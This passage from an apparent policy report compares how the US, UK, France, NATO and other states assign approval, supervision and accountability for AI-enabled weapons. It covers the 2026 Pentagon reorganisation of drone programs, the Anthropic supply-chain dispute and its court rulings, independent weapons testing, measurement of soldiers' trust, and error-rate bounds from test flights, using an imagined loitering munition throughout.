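The ministry comes closer than the Pentagon to explicitly requiring training in calibrated trust. Courses must help users adjust their trust to different conditions, and users include the people who decide whether to use a system. The ministry also considers it essential to train for unusual cases that force a team back to older methods. For example, the munition's operator might practice finding radars by eye after the software starts to label every antenna as a radar. Like the American directive, JSP 936 sets no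 test of whether the training works.

If Britain bought the munition from an American company, a British officer would have to be satisfied that its software met British policy, which would be hard if the Pentagon kept the error rates secret. The duty is weaker when Britain shares its own AI with a partner. The officer "should" check, as far as possible, that the partner's use would fit British policy, but the ministry uses "should" for good practice, not requirements.

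In its cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence described JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and told organizations that could not yet meet a requirement to understand the risk and plan how to comply. A year later, every major organization had appointed its senior officer, according to UK Defence Journal's summary of the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The appointments alone do not show whether these officers have ever stopped a project.

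### France and NATO

France assigns most of the responsibility to the military command. In 2021 an ethics committee at its defence ministry rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, by which it meant weapons that could change their own rules of operation and act outside the chain of command. The committee accepted partly autonomous ones. France and Germany then proposed at the UN talks that commanders approve the rules for using such a weapon and give it a mission with a defined objective, type of target, area and duration.

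By that definition, the munition would be only partly autonomous, because it searches for nothing but radars and stays in the valley its commander chose. France can oppose "killer robots" and still buy a weapon that the Pentagon classifies as autonomous. The French approach makes the commander's responsibility clear but does less to define that of the engineer or the program manager, whose mistakes the commander may be unable to detect.

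NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI in defence are more general. They call for clear human responsibility and for people to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. NATO leaves each member to decide which official or officer has these duties. The UK Ministry of Defence says its own principles align closely with NATO's, and it supports a NATO board that is developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A shared certificate could help an officer who commands troops from several countries, since the ministry warns that partners may develop or use AI in ways that conflict with British policy.

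### China, Russia and Israel

Much less is public about the rules of these three countries, and most of it comes from statements to foreign audiences. Readers can learn from such statements what a government is willing to defend abroad, but not what orders its officers have.

China has called for human control of weapons and has supported a ban on some autonomous ones. But Breaking Defense reports that Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight at all and nobody can shut it off after launch. The munition would fall outside that definition as long as its radio worked, and so would almost any other weapon a military would want to buy. No known public Chinese rule names the officials who must approve an AI-enhanced weapon or the officers who must supervise it.

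In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, Russia placed responsibility for using an autonomous weapon on the official who assigns the mission and gives the order, and it wanted that official to know how the weapon works. This allocates responsibility more clearly than the American directive does, but it does not cover testers and suppliers at the moment of use. No public Russian order shows whether commanders receive the necessary training. Russia argues that existing law is enough and opposes new treaty rules.

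Israel has no known public equivalent of Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936. Its military has stated that analysts must independently check the targets its software proposes, but it has not published the orders that set how long a check should take or who may skip one. Israel and China both abstained in the 2023 UN vote on autonomous weapons that Breaking Defense describes. The resolution passed with 164 states in favor, including the United States, and five against, including Russia.

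### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain and France, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is a statement of good practice with no legal force and no inspectors, and much of it resembles American policy.

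Two of its provisions concern people in the chain of command. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence uses, including weapons. Personnel who use AI, or who approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits, make judgments that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

The words "or approve" mean that the Declaration calls for training the colonel who authorizes strikes as well as the operator at the screen. Armies usually train the operator, but the colonel may know the software only from a briefing. For the munition, training might mean showing both of them cases in which the software labeled a truck as a radar with high confidence. The Declaration does not specify what kind of training reduces automation bias.

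Under the Declaration, endorsing states should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. The Declaration does not assign that job to anyone in particular. Its original version included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons decisions, which the revised version omits.

That commitment also appears in the "Blueprint for Action", which a summit in Seoul adopted in September 2024 after talks involving nearly 100 countries. Fortune (2024) reported that the blueprint was not binding and that China did not sign it.

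### The UN draft text

Talks on a treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2019 China, the United States and 96 other countries agreed on guidelines under which humans remain responsible for using autonomous weapons and states fully test the weapons before deployment, according to the South China Morning Post. The guidelines are not binding.

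An expert group has since been drafting a more detailed text. Versions that circulated in 2025 covered weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. States would have to ensure context-appropriate human judgment and control, a phrase that combines American and British terms. In practice, the commander who planned a strike would have to limit the types of target, the area and the duration, and keep the weapon within a responsible chain of command. Operators would need proper training and instructions. A careful American brigade would already do most of this with the munition, so the rules would mainly affect armies that currently do less.

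How much of that remains is uncertain. The expert group adopted a report in September 2026. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who favors a treaty, calls the report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia.

The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening delegates had put the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.

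The majority made concessions through the night. Under the text as it stood at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status.

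The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on treaty negotiations to American and Russian opposition. In Løvold's more detailed account, Russia raised the objections on the last night, and its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations. The United States had contributed mostly by weakening the wording at earlier stages.

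The conference gave commanders and operators no new duties. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere, as governments did when they banned antipersonnel mines in 1997. A treaty that the United States and Russia did not join would not bind their officers. It might still affect them when they fight beside allies who have joined, because an allied commander might have to refuse a strike that American rules allow.

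### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

In September 2026 the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. On November 20, after returning from the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI to CNBC.

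AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the agreement from the same interview. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. If the agreement covers any military decision, a person might have to approve each radar the munition selects, which Directive 3000.09 does not require. If it covers only major operations, a single munition over a valley is probably too small to count, and a general's order to start an offensive would satisfy it.

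AsiaOne's account of the agreement relies on Bessent's remarks in that interview. An earlier understanding is better documented. In November 2024, the White House said in a statement that President Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The later agreement extends beyond nuclear weapons, but its terms are much less clear. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

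Bessent, the Treasury secretary, is also outside the military chain of command, so his television interview gives American officers no new duty. A new duty would require an order from the president or the defense secretary, or a change to the directive. There is no public evidence that either government has issued such an order.

### Who approves, supervises and answers

| Text | Who approves | Who supervises | Who answers |
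|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Three senior officials, for most autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators, at "appropriate levels" of judgment | Personnel remain responsible, but no single person is named |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | The service, a defence-wide body, a senior civil servant or ministers, depending on risk | People in roles that each organization defines | A named person for each use, and others for contributing factors |
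| French position (2021) | Military command, for the rules of use | The commander who sets the mission's limits | The chain of command |
| NATO principles (2021) | Each member decides | Each member decides; people must be able to disengage the system | Humans, whom each member identifies |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Trained users and approvers | A responsible human chain of command |
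| UN draft (2025 versions) | Each state decides | Commanders who set limits, and trained operators | States, and people in a responsible chain of command |
| US-China understanding (2026) | Unspecified | A human, at least in major operations | Unspecified |

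## Who issues, maintains and updates the weapons

Once senior officials have approved the imagined munition, the US Army would normally buy thousands of them, store them, train soldiers to fly them and replace worn-out batteries. Combatant commanders decide how to use the munitions. A commander who wants a better one has to ask the Army, which weighs the request against its other expenses.

This arrangement lets commanders concentrate on fighting and lets the services plan years ahead, but it slows corrections. If an operator notices that the software keeps mistaking loaded trucks for radars, the commander can stop using the munition near roads that afternoon but has no authority over the engineers who could fix the software.

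Southern Command, which directs American forces in Latin America and the Caribbean, followed the usual pattern when it planned its own small autonomous warfare command. According to a news item from Joint Base San Antonio in Texas, that unit will operate the drones, while Southern Command works with the services and a Pentagon drone office to set it up. In mid-2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began to change the pattern for the whole military. He first moved most drone-buying decisions away from the services, then proposed a headquarters that would combine buying with operations.

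### The manager for unmanned systems

The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo Hegseth signed on June 29, puts one manager in charge of developing, buying, fielding and maintaining most small drones, robot boats and ground robots, along with the software that makes them autonomous or lets them swarm. The manager reports to the deputy secretary of defense. Only the deputy and the secretary have more authority over purchases of these systems.

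The largest existing programs stay outside the portfolio. They include the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a jet drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026). The munition would probably fall inside the portfolio as a small unmanned aircraft, although the memo does not mention loitering munitions. The Army would still sign the contract and spend the money, but on the manager's instructions.

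The manager decides whether each program may advance to the next stage, sets safety certification standards, and determines when a system is ready for mass production. The manager also oversees operational testing and can halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. The manager's authority over people and organizations "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces," so the manager could stop the Army from issuing the munition but could not tell a brigade where to send it.

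The manager also decides which information about the portfolio is secret, and other Pentagon leaders must coordinate with the manager before they discuss the development, testing or production of these systems with Congress. If the munition performed badly in towns, the office responsible for delivering it quickly would therefore have a large say in who heard about it.

The memo leaves the senior review of autonomous weapons in place but involves the reviewers more closely in the program. An executive board will direct and advise the manager. Its members include three of the four officials who vote in senior reviews: the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for research and for acquisition. The fourth, the under secretary for policy, must coordinate all policy on unmanned systems with the manager. Reviewers who know a program well may ask better questions,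 but they may also find it awkward to reject a munition they have spent a year supporting.

Hegseth did not name anyone to the post in the memo or set a date for an appointment. The manager must list the programs in the portfolio within 90 days of being appointed and produce a plan that includes criteria for starting production within 120 days of being appointed.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the new headquarters on September 30 in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have "service-like authorities" and "fuse procurement with operations at scale." It would be the military's 12th combatant command, Peniston (2026) wrote in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational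 change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that a four-star general or admiral would lead it and that each service would set up a subordinate command to work with it.

The Pentagon has not published a list of these service-like authorities. The closest precedent is Special Operations Command, which Congress created through a 1986 law and which buys specialized equipment for its own troops. Punaro (2026), in *The lesson of 1986 for the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare command*, argues that the question is much the same today, since drones have become central to how America fights. If the new command resembled Special Operations Command, it could buy the munition, write the training course and prepare the operators. It is less clear whether it would also command strikes or hand trained units to the regional commanders.

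For now the work belongs to a team called Project Agincourt. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former energy trader and Marine who is on leave from running the Pentagon's office for commercial technology. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who has led the development of unmanned boats and aircraft. Both report directly to Hegseth. Enlisted sailors rarely have so much influence over a new headquarters, and Strasiser's role should help keep operators' problems in view.

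On November 30 West and Strasiser issued a one-page memo with their timetable, which Vincent obtained.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Direct the services on robotics career fields |
| December 31, 2026 | Confer with Congress on the powers the command needs |
| January 7, 2027 | Send the president a choice of commander |
| October 1, 2027 | Reach initial capability |

Congress could disrupt most of this. A new combatant command needs authorization in law, according to Vincent, and the Senate must confirm its commander. The Senate Armed Services Committee is sympathetic. Its June draft of the defense bill called for a four-star command for robot warfare, as Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, reported more than three months before Hegseth's speech. Money may be harder to get. The start-up funds depend on a reconciliation bill, which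 the Senate can pass by simple majority, but its passage was in doubt in late October, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

If Congress does not act, West and Strasiser wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Hegseth created the portfolio manager post and gave it wide powers by memo, which shows how far such delegation could go. But he could not delegate powers that only Congress can grant, and he or a later secretary could close a headquarters built on delegation.

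Someone also needs to decide how the new command and the portfolio manager will divide their work. Both are supposed to bring scattered drone programs together, and both would have authority over buying. The June memo could not settle this because Hegseth had not yet announced the command. Until someone does, an operator might report a faulty munition to both offices with no assurance that either would fix it.

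### Robotics as a career

Hegseth also announced new frameworks for military occupational specialties, the job categories that determine what service members learn and how they are promoted. He wanted "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters." Usually, a soldier may learn to fly a drone in a short course, use it for a year and then move to an unrelated job. A specialist could work with these systems for ten years and see how several versions of the same software fail.

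That experience should help specialists calibrate their trust in the munition, because someone who has watched it make mistakes in towns for years has better reason to doubt it there than someone who has read a warning in a manual. But if only the specialists understand the software, the infantry colonel who draws the search area may simply accept their advice. Career fields for operators will not solve this problem unless commanders' courses change too.

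### Speed and readiness

Hegseth based his case for a single headquarters on Ukraine. He said the lesson of that war was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt," whatever type of drone a military uses. Under the usual division, the operator's complaint about the truck problem has to go through the brigade, the regional command and the Army before it reaches an engineer. In a combined headquarters, the engineer might meet the operator the same week.

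A single headquarters could also make accountability clearer. At present the Army can blame a bad strike on how the brigade used the munition, and the brigade can blame the Army's testing. A commander responsible for buying, training and operations would have fewer others to blame.

But somebody also has to judge whether the munition is ready, and an organization with delivery targets has a reason to be lenient. In January, the Department of War (2026) ordered the leaders of its priority AI projects to demonstrate progress to senior officials every month and to have users try a first version within six months. In a June memo, Hegseth told the whole department that "speed of execution is paramount" in supporting the portfolio manager. This pressure can matter even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the munition misidentifies three objects in 40 test flights. A tester with no deadline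 might ask for another 100 flights, while a manager who has promised munitions by October might decide that three errors are acceptable.

The manager's power to halt fielding is a weak safeguard here, because a manager who used it would miss their own targets. Other safeguards remain, including the legal review, the senior review and the director of operational test and evaluation, who works outside the manager's office. However, the director approves test plans mainly for the largest programs, and the manager's portfolio excludes the largest existing ones. The manager would therefore have the most influence over testing in programs whose test plans the director does not normally approve.

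The argument for speed supports having buyers, engineers and operators work together, but it does not require giving them the final say on whether a weapon is ready. An outside tester who had not promised a delivery date could make that decision. If the tester had to rule within, say, two weeks, the munition would be delayed only slightly.

### Why the software needs continuous management

An AI-enhanced munition may change several times in the six months after it passes its tests, whereas a rifle will normally work the same way throughout. Engineers might retrain the munition's recognition software on new pictures so that it can find radars under snow. Retraining adjusts the whole network, so the new version may find more radars in winter and also mistake more trucks for them.

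A smaller change, one that involves no new code or newly trained model, can matter as much. Recognition software typically gives each object a confidence score, and the munition attacks only objects that score above a set threshold. If someone lowers the threshold from 90 to 80, the munition will find more camouflaged radars but also attack more of the wrong objects.

Pressure to update quickly will probably grow. Open Arsenal, one of the Pentagon's January projects, has the stated goal of "turning intel into weapons in hours not years." Breaking Defense suggested that this might mean rapid updates to weapons' software and to the data files that help them deal with newly discovered enemy technology. A new file could be loaded into the munition within hours, but that is hardly enough time to test it in flights over many kinds of town.

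AI now also writes some of the software. An instruction that took effect on September 8 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Developers remain "fully accountable" for code they generate with AI. The services and agencies must check that an AI system meets its performance benchmarks before deployment, and keep checking during operation.

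The following table for the munition is based on the instruction and Directive 3000.09. Where the public rules name no approver, it lists the likely one.

| Change | Who decides | Further checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes new code for calling off an attack | A human reviewer must approve it | Security tests, and a check that critical safety features still work |
| Engineers retrain the recognition software | Probably the Army's program office, under the portfolio manager | Performance benchmarks; the Pentagon's test office can order more tests |
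| Someone lowers the confidence threshold | Probably the same office | The same, if the Army treats a new setting as a change to the system |
| The Army adds tanks as targets | Senior officials, if the change differs substantially from what they approved | New tests and probably two new senior reviews |

The threshold is the weakest point in this arrangement because it affects every target selection by the munition, yet it looks like a minor setting and a technician might be able to change it in minutes. The Army could treat any change to the threshold as a new version of the weapon and test it accordingly.

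Gradual change is harder to control. Ten updates might each change a munition too little to seem to need a senior review, but together make it behave very differently from the version the officials approved. Comparing each update with the approved version, as well as with the previous one, would reveal the cumulative change.

Record-keeping will help only partly. The September instruction requires a record of the AI models and significant datasets that developers use to generate or test software. From that record, an investigator could learn which AI tool helped write the munition's code, but would also need to know which version of the recognition software the munition was running when it hit the truck, and what threshold the software was using.

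Operators need the same information before a mission. An operator who has learned over six months when to doubt the munition may misjudge it the morning after an update. If half the brigade's munitions have the new version and half the old, the operator needs to know which version the munition on the launcher has.

### Suppliers and their contracts

Suppliers usually understand their software better than the military does, so the Pentagon often needs them to make these changes. But NSPM-11 denies suppliers the power to disable military AI and requires contracts to ensure that they cannot "materially modify" it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). In his assessment with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, reads this as a ban on modifying the AI without the government's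 knowledge and approval. On that reading, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can send a correction, but the government has to accept it before it reaches the troops.

The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, led to both provisions.

Much of the public evidence on that dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for military customers to allow work such as offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence, but still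 forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. An intelligence officer could have used Claude to sort reports about radars in the valley, but presumably the Army could not have let it choose which radars to attack and launch the munitions by itself.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users typed, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. To update a model, Anthropic had to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and the companies hosting the model tested before the Pentagon approved it.

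In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, but Anthropic refused.

### The argument over who may set limits

Hegseth's central argument was that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military," and he wrote that troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech." Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave a more specific reason. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable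 or alter Claude during a military operation.

Amodei replied that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions," and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave." He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

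Amodei's point about reliability resembles a manufacturer's warning that a rocket motor may fail below a certain temperature. The military should want to hear such a warning and can test whether it is true. But a desperate commander may still choose to fire the rocket in the cold, and a contractual ban takes away that choice. Anthropic also had reasons that testing could not confirm or refute, since it told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values."

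Michael's account of the phone call is the Pentagon's best evidence that a supplier might enter the chain of command. A commander who needed an exception at 3 a.m. would depend on the judgment of someone with no military authority. His warning about sabotage is much weaker. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had access to installed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

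The phrase "all lawful uses" leaves much to the Pentagon's discretion, because the department itself sets many of the limits on lawful use. Directive 3000.09 bans no type of weapon, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Nguyen thinks the dispute left open whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should set the limits. He favors Congress, which could at least set limits that neither a supplier nor a defense secretary could change alone.

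Suppliers do have influence as advisers. On the day he announced the new command, Hegseth also introduced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare whose co-directors include Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril. Advice on future technology may have more effect on which weapons troops eventually receive than restrictions on how the Pentagon uses current products.

### The court rulings

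Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, and the lawsuits concerned the government's other actions. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the designation was dated March 3. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from military systems within 180 days. Yet on March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

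The Pentagon had used two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. Judge Lin's case concerned a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with it. She also noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose its own suppliers.

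In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) spoke for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He agreed with Lin that national security should not end judicial review, but argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the supply of vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply decline to buy Claude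 and that Hegseth had to consider milder measures first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The decision supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explained. It does not revive the broader ban on unrelated business, which Lin found unlawful under the other law.

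On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Neither ruling decides the general question of whether a supplier may limit military use of its AI. A company can still propose such limits and the Pentagon can refuse them, but the company now has reason to fear consequences beyond losing the contract.

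CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticized the D.C. Circuit's September ruling on Anthropic for increasing uncertainty among contractors. CCIA is a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. That uncertainty could affect safety, because a supplier that doubts its software is fit for some military task might keep quiet, and testers and operators would then lose a warning from the people who know the model best.

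The Pentagon aims to avoid depending on one company by using several. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the rapid adoption of advanced models from multiple vendors among the aims of NSPM-11. Having several vendors gives the Pentagon an alternative when one refuses its terms, but each replacement model has its own errors, so testers must repeat their evaluation and operators must relearn when to doubt the model.

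## What tests can show, and who runs them

Troops have good reason to rely on a weapon only if someone has measured how often it fails, and that rate can change with every new software version. Engineers from the supplier and the program office run developmental tests first. Ordinary troops then use the weapon in operational tests, and after it is fielded, the units that have it report problems.

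In developmental tests of the imagined loitering munition, engineers might run its recognition software on 50,000 stored pictures of radars and trucks, fly it over a range without a warhead, and jam its radio to see whether it breaks off as designed. They know the munition well and can fix it between flights. That helps them find faults, but their tests show little about how a tired soldier would operate it three weeks after finishing the training course.

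In the operational test, a platoon receives the munition with its manual and training course, then uses it against soldiers who play the enemy and set out decoys. The platoon may find problems that testing on pictures cannot reveal. For example, the label "radar, 91%" might cover the part of the video that the operator most needs to see.

| Stage | Who runs it | Who oversees it | Who can stop the weapon |
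|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Engineers from the supplier and program office | Under secretary for research and engineering | The program's managers and, for most autonomous weapons, the senior reviewers |
| Operational testing | The service's test organization, with ordinary troops | Director of operational test and evaluation, for programs on an oversight list | Officials who approve production and fielding |
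| Checks after fielding | Units and the service that owns the weapon | The service, using the director's standards for collecting data | Commanders, within their own units; the service or, for most small drones, the portfolio manager |

The director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's test office, approves test plans for programs on the oversight list, judges whether the results show that a weapon works in combat conditions, and reports to the secretary of defense and Congress. Federal law has long kept major programs out of full production until they complete operational testing, so the director can hold up a program by refusing to approve a weak plan. But the director cannot cancel a weapon. Other officials decide whether to buy it, and they may go ahead despite a bad report. Weapons outside the director's oversight still need operational tests under Directive 3000.09,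 but the service plans those tests without the director's approval.

### Why testers should not answer to the program office

A program manager who has a deadline and also chooses the test range, weather and targets may test the munition against ten radars in an open field, with no farm trucks present. The results could mislead a brigade even if nobody falsified anything.

Congress created the test office in 1983 because of unrealistic tests and the failures that followed. *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E* describes missile tests against dummy targets that did not simulate Soviet jets. It quotes Republican Senator William Roth on the attitude he saw at the time: "Buy it now, Band-Aid it later." *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), also cites the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the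 test failures of the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun, which the Pentagon canceled in 1985. In 1986, after unrealistic tests of the Bradley fighting vehicle, Congress added live-fire testing, which includes shooting real munitions at vehicles to see whether crews would survive.

Testers can also be too separate from a program. If they first see the munition when it is nearly finished, they will find its faults when repairs cost most. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, considers it good practice to involve testers early. In December 2025 GAO found that the policies covering most weapons spending largely omitted this practice, according to an August 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the audit's 13 recommendations, according to the letter.

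Testers can join a program early and still be independent, as long as someone other than the program manager reads their reports and decides their promotions. For small drones, Hegseth's June 2026 memo reduced that independence, because the portfolio manager who must deliver the drones also oversees their operational testing.

### How researchers record soldiers' trust

Exercises with new weapons are also a chance to measure trust, because soldiers use the weapons long enough to change their minds about them. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Army laboratory in New Jersey followed 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, through six events ranging from a tabletop war game to live firing.

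For one annual exercise, the researchers spent a month with the soldiers, starting before the soldiers trained on the new equipment. Platoons and then companies fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks, with simulated munitions. Commanders and operators carried audio recorders, operators wore body cameras, and the researchers filmed from tripods and on foot. Eleven members of a platoon that used an armed drone answered a trust questionnaire before training, after training, after the platoon's missions and after the company's missions. By comparing the four sets of answers, researchers can see how much trust soldiers gain in training and how much of it remains after mock battles.

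The team also rebuilt the exercises in simulation, with the same terrain, controllers and weapons, and added difficulties and errors that operators and machines had run into in the earlier events. Twenty-six soldiers then used a virtual armed drone and a virtual four-legged robot with a gun, while the researchers measured how well they performed and how much they relied on the machines. A simulation can put all 26 soldiers in the same situation, and the researchers know the right answer. A mock battle happens only once, and nobody may know afterward whether the object behind the trees was really a radar.

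Testers need to know what each object really is, because an operator can accept the software's labels about as often as they are right and still judge them badly. Suppose the munition's software labels 100 objects in a town as radars and is right about 70 of them. Two operators each accept 70 labels. The first accepts 65 correct labels and 5 wrong ones. The second accepts 49 correct and 21 wrong, which is what choosing at random would produce on average. Both might give the software the same score on a questionnaire, but the second would attack about four times as many wrong objects.

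The questionnaire was difficult to write. The laboratory wanted a new one because researchers had tested existing questionnaires mostly on civilians and on young service members with little field experience. Its version asked soldiers to compare the machine with a "battle buddy" at jobs such as covering a flank or avoiding fire on friendly troops. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer in similar ways.

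One group of questions asked whether the machine worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and another how it compared with a soldier. The last group made little sense, because its questions were positive about trust but the answers counted against trust. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, perhaps partly because some questions asked two things at once. The answers came from 67 soldiers in total across three events, so the questions might group differently in a larger sample.

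The live-fire events also showed that soldiers would have been right to distrust these particular machines. Eighteen soldiers used drones to drop training rounds on targets, and the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot malfunctioned before the planned live firing at targets, and only four of six soldiers zeroed its gun (adjusted its aim to match where the rounds land) and finished a round of practice. The researchers were still analyzing their recordings when they published, so the study is better evidence of how to measure soldiers' trust than of how much trust they have.

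### What 300 flights without an error prove

Suppose the munition flies 300 test missions over mixed traffic and never attacks the wrong object. A munition that sometimes attacks the wrong object could have the same record, so these tests would not justify the Army in telling the brigade that the munition never makes this mistake.

Let *p* be the chance of a wrong attack on any one flight. If each flight's result is independent of the others, the chance of 300 flights without a wrong attack is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.0099, just under 1 percent.

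A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate *p* at about 3/*n* after *n* flights without an error. It works because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. For 300 flights the bound is 3/300, or 1 percent, so a perfect test record is consistent with up to about 100 attacks on wrong objects in 10,000 uses.

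| True chance of a wrong attack | Expected wrong attacks in 10,000 uses | Chance of 300 test flights without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 74% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 22% |
| 1% | 100 | 5% |
| 2% | 200 | 0.2% |

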